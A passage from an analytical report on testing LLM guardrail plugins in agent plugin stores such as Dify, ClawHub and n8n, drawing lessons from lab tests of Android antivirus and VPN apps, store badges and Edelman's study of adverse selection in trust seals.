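### A test that a store could run

A store could still measure ordinary performance, which is what most users want to know. A reasonable procedure would be:

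1. Ask the author for a claim with the five details above, and test that claim. A guardrail for English jailbreaks shouldn't lose marks for missing leaked passwords.
2. Write a private set of messages for each kind of claim, with perhaps 1,000 attacks and 3,000 harmless messages. If a guardrail caught 95% of 1,000 attacks, the interval would be about 93% to 96%. The harmless messages should include difficult ones, such as code reviews and news reports about hacking.
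3. Install the plugin as a user would, at its default settings, and send every message through it. Count a timeout as an approval if the plugin lets the message pass. Waibl and colleagues left out responses without a verdict, which is fair for comparing models, but gpt-oss-20b gave no verdict on about a fifth of the harmful-request test, and a user would have to live with that.
4. Test again for every new version, and on a schedule for guardrails that rely on a remote service.
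5. Replace part of the set each time. Run one unchanging guard model on every edition, so that a drop in all the scores points to harder messages and not to worse guardrails.
6. Publish recall and the false-positive rate together, with their intervals, the version and the date.

Step 6 could include results at several thresholds. *Confidently Wrong* describes the alternative of fixing a low false-positive rate for every detector and comparing how many attacks each one catches at that rate. This makes products easier to compare, but the setting tested may not be the one users get.

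The published rules at ClawHub, Dify and n8n don't provide for testing whether a guardrail works. The closest example is TrueFoundry's *Benchmarking LLM Guardrail Providers*. TrueFoundry sells a gateway, software that routes a company's messages to AI models, and its customers can choose among guardrails from several outside providers. It tested providers on personal data, harmful content and prompt injection, using 400 samples for each task, about half of them harmless. With 200 attacks, a measured recall of 95% could mean a true recall anywhere from 91% to 97%. TrueFoundry also chose which providers to connect, whereas a public store receives plugins from strangers.

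Guardrails AI is another partial case. It runs a store of ready-made checks and publishes the AI Guardrails Index, but it competes with the products it ranks. Waibl and colleagues have no such conflict and publish a leaderboard, but they describe their benchmark as a snapshot. They also share their test sets with approved researchers, so the sets are not secret enough for a store to rely on for long.

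### Objections to testing in the store

Running the tests is cheap. At the prices that Waibl and colleagues paid, sending 4,000 messages five times (20,000 in total) would cost less than $3 with Qwen3Guard and about $25 with the most expensive general model they used on jailbreaks. At a fifth of a second per message, it would take a little over an hour. Commercial guardrails may charge more, and a store needs an account with each vendor. For example, Dify tells users of the Palo Alto plugin to contact Palo Alto if they don't have access.

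Most of the expense is people's time. Two of the *BELLS-O* researchers approved every prompt in their 1,400-prompt set and discussed the ones they disagreed on. If writing and checking a message takes five minutes, 4,000 messages take about 330 hours. The store can use the same set to test every guardrail that makes the same kind of claim, so the cost per plugin falls as the catalogue grows, although the store has to keep writing new messages.

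Having a language model write the test prompts would save time but can bias the results. In Waibl and colleagues' first run, a small Mistral model scored 97%, well ahead of the others. A modified Mistral model had written the synthetic prompts, and the researchers suspect that the small model recognised the related model's style. After another model reworded those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other systems' scores changed little.

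Leakage is harder to solve. A guardrail that runs on the vendor's server receives every test message, so the set stops being private the first time the store uses it. The vendor could train on the messages, deliberately or because it trains on all its traffic. Suppose the store has a pool of 10,000 attacks and draws 1,000 at random for each test. After five tests, the vendor has seen about 41% of the pool. If its guardrail catches all of those and 80% of the rest, its next score will be about 88%, although its performance on new attacks hasn't changed.

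A store can make it harder for vendors to learn its test messages by retiring them after a few uses and testing from accounts that look like ordinary customers. It can also compare scores on old and new messages. If a plugin catches 98% of the old messages and 80% of the new ones, its vendor has probably seen the old ones, unless the new ones are harder. The store can check whether they are harder by running both sets through a reference model that stays the same.

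Liability might deter a store from testing guardrails and publishing the scores, even if the tests were free. A user who loses data after installing a guardrail with a published recall of 95% may blame the store, and a vendor with a poor score may threaten to sue. Publishing intervals and dates with the score would make it clearer that it is a measurement, but some users will still read it as a guarantee. Vendors' terms of service are a more immediate obstacle. Young left commercial services out of his study because their terms restrict adversarial testing. Unlike an outside researcher, a store can require vendors to permit testing as a condition of being listed.

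The store would also have to keep a collection of harmful material. Waibl and colleagues control access to their data, particularly the set of harmful answers, and declined to hand-write prompts about harming children. A store could limit its own tests to prompt injection and leaked credentials, where harmless stand-ins work well, such as a fake password or an injected instruction to do something trivial.

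## What badges meant for earlier security apps

Testing guardrails would be new for agent plugin stores, but app stores have sold protective products for years. Like guardrails, antivirus and VPN apps need deep access to do their job, and users can rarely tell whether they work. Laboratories and universities have tested hundreds of these apps, so there is a record of how many worked after a store had accepted them.

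### Antivirus apps

An app called Virus Shield was sold on Google Play as a malware scanner. It showed a progress bar and reported that the phone was free of malicious apps, but it didn't scan anything. Thousands of people paid for it, and Google later refunded them. The case prompted AV-Comparatives, an Austrian testing laboratory, to start testing Android antivirus apps in bulk in 2017.

For its *Android Test 2019* (2019), AV-Comparatives downloaded 250 antivirus apps from Google Play and installed each on a real phone with its optional protections switched on. On every phone, an automated system then tried to download, open, install and run 2,000 of the most common Android malware samples of 2018. An antivirus app got credit for stopping a sample at any of these steps. The laboratory also tried 100 popular harmless apps, to catch antivirus apps that flag everything.

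The samples were so well known that AV-Comparatives expected any genuine product to catch at least 90% of them. Only 51 of the 250 apps did, and 23 of those caught every sample. Another 29 caught between 45% and 90%. The laboratory judged 138 to be ineffective or unreliable, and the remaining 32 had disappeared from the store in the two months before publication. Google's scanner, Play Protect, caught 68.8%.

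About half of the rejected apps caught very little malware. The other half blocked plenty of it, but only because they blocked nearly everything. Their package files contained a list of trusted names, such as any app name beginning with "com.adobe.", and they treated other apps as threats. Some were missing from their own lists and reported themselves as dangerous. Malware could get past these apps by adopting a trusted name.

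A reviewer who tried such an app on a few malware samples and a few famous apps might well have seen a perfect result. AV-Comparatives suspected that other apps were "likely to pass some quick checks" because they recognised a handful of very old samples. A guardrail that recognises only ten famous jailbreaks would also get a perfect result if a reviewer tried three of them.

According to the headline of AV-Comparatives' press release *250 antivirus apps for Android tested* (2019), more than two thirds of the apps block less than 30% of threats. The full report doesn't support this, because the two thirds include apps that were no longer in the store and apps that blocked nearly everything. The better figure is 55%, the share of apps that the laboratory tested and found inadequate.

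Many of the apps licensed their detection engine from another company, and some caught less malware than that company's own app. Zemana's app caught 97.3% of the malware, while three apps that used its engine caught 63.8%. The licensees told the laboratory that settings, older engine versions and bugs could explain such gaps. Likewise, a plugin that wraps a respected guard model and names it in its description may perform worse than the model does in a benchmark.

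The other finding was that the developers of 16 apps hadn't adapted them to Android 8. The new system no longer notified these apps when the user installed something, so their real-time protection missed new apps altogether. AV-Comparatives tested them on Android 6 instead, where four of them caught 99.8% or more. Those scores were accurate for Android 6 but didn't reflect how the apps performed on newer phones.

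A year earlier, the laboratory had found almost 40% of the apps inadequate. In 2019 it tested 46 more apps but found no more usable ones, so the wider choice in the store had not given users more protection. Most of the 250 apps were rated four stars or higher.

### VPN apps

A VPN (virtual private network) app sends a phone's traffic through an encrypted tunnel to the provider's server, so that others, such as the owner of a Wi-Fi network, can't read it. The provider can see where the traffic goes, and an app that handles that information badly can leave its users worse off.

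Ikram, Vallina-Rodriguez and colleagues (2016), in *An Analysis of the Privacy and Security Risks*, searched more than 1.4 million apps on Google Play and found 283 that requested Android's VPN permission. About two thirds offered ordinary VPN services, and the rest included firewalls, antivirus apps and company tools. The researchers then ran 150 of the apps by hand over three months:

- 18% used a tunnel with no encryption at all.
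- 66% sent DNS lookups outside the tunnel. These are the requests that turn a website's name into an address, so they reveal which sites a person visits.
- Two inserted their own code into the web pages that users opened, for advertising and tracking.

In the same study, 38% of the 283 apps triggered a malware warning from at least one antivirus engine on VirusTotal, but only 4% triggered warnings from more than five, so the higher figure needs to be read with care. Users noticed little of this. Ikram and colleagues classified 4,593 one- and two-star reviews of the most popular VPN apps and found that nearly a third complained of bugs, crashes or battery drain, while about 1% mentioned privacy, security or suspicious permissions.

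*MVPNalyzer* (Wang, Ortwein and colleagues, 2026) followed up on this work with 281 working VPN apps collected from Google Play in November 2024. The study visited 50 websites through each app and compared the traffic inside and outside the tunnel. Four apps (1.4%) had unencrypted tunnels, and 24 (8.5%) leaked DNS lookups. These rates are much lower than in 2016, although part of the drop may come from the method. The newer study left out apps that weren't general-purpose VPNs, and counted a leak only when nearly all the visited sites, or a lookup for a made-up test address, showed up outside the tunnel.

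Other faults remained common. Sixty-one apps sent or received some of their own data unencrypted. Five of these received their VPN settings that way, so an attacker on the network could redirect the user to a hostile server. Eight of the 61 had declared in their settings that they would not send unencrypted traffic, so a reviewer who relied on that declaration would have approved them.

Wang and colleagues also checked many VPN makers' advertised claim that censors can't block their apps. Simple, widely available methods identified 169 of the apps as VPNs, and 110 of those claimed, directly or by implication, to get around blocking. This is a claim about effectiveness, like a guardrail's, and the researchers could test it only by running the apps and examining the traffic.

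Researchers had to do much of this testing by hand because the usual automated tool taps the screen at random and may never get the VPN to connect. One app requires the user to pet a virtual husky first. A store that relied on random taps could run an app like this for hours without ever turning on its protection.

### What Google's VPN labels check

Google Play has two labels that bear on VPN apps. The older one marks apps that have had an independent security review. The Hacker News (2023) reported that Google gave this label a banner for VPN apps because they handle sensitive data. To earn the label, an app must pass the Mobile Application Security Assessment (MASA), in which an outside laboratory checks it against a public security standard covering areas such as data storage, cryptography and communication with servers. According to AdGuard, whose VPN has passed, people at the laboratory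 examine the app themselves at Level 2.

Google added the "Verified" badge in January 2025, so far only for VPN apps. About two dozen had it at launch, according to Android Authority, out of hundreds or possibly thousands in the store. The published criteria, which Google says are not exhaustive, include the following:

- The app follows Google Play's safety rules and has passed MASA at Level 2.
- It has been in the store for at least 90 days, with at least 10,000 installs and 250 reviews.
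- The developer has an account registered to an organisation, and the app meets Google's requirements for supporting recent versions of Android.
- The developer has filled in the store's "Data safety" section, including statements that the app has had an independent review and encrypts data in transit.

None of these criteria requires testing the protection a VPN promises. A laboratory could find the app's code sound while the provider's servers record every site its customers visit. The criteria also don't mention checking whether browsing traffic leaks out of the tunnel, a check Wang and colleagues ran, though a Level 2 reviewer might notice a leak while examining the app.

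The badge provides little support for the data-handling claim either. A developer must complete the "Data safety" section to earn the badge, but Google says that the independent review does not verify whether the section is accurate or complete. Google tells developers that its own review is "not designed to verify" this either, although it acts on discrepancies that it detects.

Zou and Lin (2025), in *Helping users find trusted apps on Google Play*, told developers that the badge is "proof that your VPN app invests in app safety". That fairly describes passing an outside review, which would be a useful filter for apps built by amateurs. But users choose a VPN for privacy, and many will read "Verified" as a claim about privacy. Wang and colleagues worry that such labels may work "more as marketing signals than meaningful security guarantees". Their study can't show whether this is true of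 Google's badge, because they collected their apps two months before Google introduced it.

VPN Proxy Master illustrates how hard a label can be to interpret. In *Hidden Links*, Mixon-Baca, Knockel and Crandall (2025) examined VPN apps whose providers hide that they are connected. In two families of these apps, every user had the same built-in password. The researchers confirmed that anyone who extracted it could decrypt the traffic of other users on the same network. Open Technology Fund's *VPN Transparency Report* (2025) lists VPN Proxy Master, with 100 million downloads, among these providers' apps.

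In September 2025, VPN Proxy Master (2025) announced that it had passed MASA "once again" and that its review badge was valid until August 2026. The maker may have removed the password before the laboratory tested the app, so the reviewers did not necessarily miss it. But a user who knew about both reports could not tell from the badge whether the problem had been fixed.

### Chrome's Featured badge

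Chrome's "Featured" badge, which Google is retiring, was a mark of quality, not specifically of security. In *Значок Featured не спас* ("The Featured badge didn't help"), Antipov (2026) reported in June that researchers had found a disguised, dormant mechanism for running other people's code remotely in an extension with the badge. This isn't evidence that anybody's data had left the browser, but Manifest V3, the current extension format, is supposed to rule out such a mechanism.

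A month later, Google and Microsoft removed ModHeader, an extension with 1.6 million installs across their stores. SC Media's *Malicious ModHeader extension pulled from Chrome and Edge stores* (2026) reports that one version contained hidden code to collect the domains a user visited, encrypt them and upload them daily to a Chinese-owned server. The extension also displayed adverts. SC Media says the collection was off by default, but Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts get Google, Microsoft to pull trusted ModHeader*, writes that the extension was sending out users' data.

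ModHeader was a popular, trusted extension, and the reports don't connect it with the Featured badge. If SC Media is right about the default setting, reviewers would have found the collection mechanism by reading the extension's code but would have seen no collection in its traffic. The extension's popularity didn't protect users from a bad version, and a badge earned with an earlier version wouldn't have either.

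### Trust seals and adverse selection

These labels tell users less than users think. *Adverse Selection in Online “Trust” Certifications* (Edelman, 2009) argues that a weak certificate can also be worse than none, because it attracts the wrong applicants, a problem economists call adverse selection. Honest companies with good reputations gain little from a certificate, while companies with something to hide gain a great deal and can easily get one if the certifier barely checks.

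Edelman starts with a test that any useful seal has to pass. Seeing a seal should make a sensible customer more confident that a website is trustworthy. By Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, that happens only if

P(seal | trustworthy) > P(seal | untrustworthy)

In words, trustworthy sites must hold the seal more often than untrustworthy ones, regardless of how strict the certifier sounds. Edelman also proves an equivalent condition that is easier to measure: the share of trustworthy sites must be higher among sites with the seal than among sites without it.

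He applied this to two seals that were common on shopping and registration pages. He judged the sites using data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose advisory board he sat on. SiteAdvisor's automated systems signed up to websites with new email addresses to see how much junk mail followed. They also installed the programs that sites offered, to check for spyware.

| Seal | Untrustworthy sites with the seal | Untrustworthy sites without it |
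|---|---|---|
| TRUSTe | 50 of 924 (5.4%) | 13,148 of 528,457 (2.5%) |
| BBBOnLine privacy seal | 3 of 287 (1.0%) | 13,196 of 529,094 (2.5%) |

Sites with the TRUSTe seal were more than twice as likely to be untrustworthy as sites without it. The difference remained when Edelman allowed for a site's popularity and type, and when he compared only sites with downloads or sign-up forms, which have more ways to fail. The seal also seems to have got worse over time. By SiteAdvisor's later measurements, none of the 28 sites with the seal in January 1998 were untrustworthy, compared with 3.4% of the 1,554 sites that had it in January 2006.

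The company behind TRUSTe was paid by the sites it certified, relied heavily on their own descriptions, and had revoked two certificates in ten years. BBBOnLine investigated applicants in more detail. Its results look much better, but they rest on three bad sites, and the difference was not statistically significant. BBBOnLine also had a backlog and had issued only 631 certificates. It later closed the programme to new applicants.

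Edelman suggests that worthless seals survive because some customers are slow to learn to ignore them and others never do, so a certifier can stay in business for years on the reputation of its first, respectable members. If all customers learned to ignore such seals, nobody would pay for them.

### The case for some screening

TRUSTe (2006) rejected the study's conclusion, saying that an average of 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site first had to change its policies, practices or website. If so, the process removed some bad applicants and improved others, and a customer might reasonably prefer a site that had been through it.

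Both this and Edelman's result can be true. Suppose a store has 1,000 plugins, 100 of them bad, and its reviewers reject half of the bad ones and none of the good ones.

1. If every developer has to apply, 900 good plugins and 50 bad ones pass. The share of bad plugins falls from 10% to 5.3%, so the review helps.
2. If the badge is optional, developers choose. Say 20% of the good plugins' developers apply, and 60% of the bad ones'. Then 180 good plugins and 30 bad ones get the badge, and 14.3% of badged plugins are bad.

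The reviewers are equally good in both cases. An optional badge is a good sign only if bad developers are less than twice as likely to apply as good ones. If reviewers rejected 90% of the bad plugins, the badge would be misleading only if bad developers were more than ten times as likely to apply.

For basic harmlessness, plugin stores mostly resemble the first case. Dify and ClawHub review what they list, so developers can't opt out and still be listed. Verification on n8n is optional, but honest developers have a strong reason to apply because n8n Cloud requires it. Identity checks are also useful. TechRadar's *Hundreds of fake Chrome VPN extensions impersonating NordVPN, Proton, and more* describes fakes that a label confirming the publisher would help users tell from the real products.

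None of the three stores' published rules calls for rejecting a guardrail that doesn't work. If effective and ineffective guardrails pass equally often, the two sides of Edelman's inequality are equal, and the label carries no information about protection. Ineffective guardrails may even get clean labels more easily than effective ones. A plugin that compares messages with a short keyword list needs no outside server and few dependencies or permissions, so scanners find little to flag. A plugin with a capable guard model has to include large libraries or send text to a vendor, which scanners are more likely to flag.

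That last step is an inference, but a store could check it by running all its guardrails against one private set of messages and comparing those that have a label with those that don't. Edelman could make this kind of comparison for websites because SiteAdvisor had measured about half a million of them independently of the seals. Without such measurements, a misleading label could last, just as the antivirus apps kept their four-star ratings.

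### Dify's grades

The security grades that Dify is developing avoid several of these weaknesses, because they come from evidence about a package and not from an application form. As of 25 August 2026, Dify described the grades as part of a framework that was still evolving. The planned meanings are:

| Grade | What it would mean for the current version |
|---|---|
| S | The scan is complete and found no high or medium risks. Information on dependencies, permissions and domains is complete. The author is verified, and the plugin has had an additional review. |
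| A | The scan is complete and found no high risks. Information on dependencies and domains is largely complete. |
| B | Something needs attention, such as older dependencies, low or medium risks, an unverified author, or gaps in the scan or the list of domains. |
| C | There is a clear risk, such as a serious vulnerability, abnormal permissions, an undeclared connection that carries sensitive data, or a suspicious history. |
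| Unscanned | The scan hasn't finished or has failed, or there is too little evidence. |

Dify would restrict or remove a plugin with confirmed malicious behaviour, or send it to a human reviewer, without first grading it on the scale.

Every criterion concerns harmlessness or disclosure. A guardrail from a verified author might check messages against a nearly empty keyword file. It would have no dependencies to go out of date, contact no domains and need no unusual permissions, so it would qualify for an S unless the additional review involves sending it attacks, which the criteria don't mention. An excellent guardrail from an unverified author would get a B. Both grades would be correct under Dify's criteria, but a customer using them to decide which plugin stops more attacks would pick the wrong one.

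Dify's rule that every upgrade needs a new scan can put actively maintained guardrails at a disadvantage. If an author adds new attack patterns every week, the plugin goes back to "Unscanned" each time, at least until the scan finishes. An abandoned guardrail triggers no rescans, so it may keep a good grade until something else prompts one, even as attackers move on to methods it was not built to detect. Dify could reduce the problem by scanning updates before offering them to users and by showing the date of the last release beside the grade.

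The "Official" label needs the same caution, because it doesn't establish that anyone is maintaining the plugin. Dify's Marketplace had 263 entries with that label on 31 July 2026, while Dify's reviewers reported 99 plugins as actively maintained. Dify warns that the two numbers count different things, so the difference doesn't show that 164 official plugins are neglected.

Dify is planning how to divide limited staff time across its plugin catalogue. It would rank plugins by use and importance, and its maintenance scenarios range from 30 to 120 person-days per quarter. Writing and checking the 4,000 test messages described earlier would take about 330 hours, or 41 working days, which is a third of the time in the largest scenario and more than the total in the smallest.
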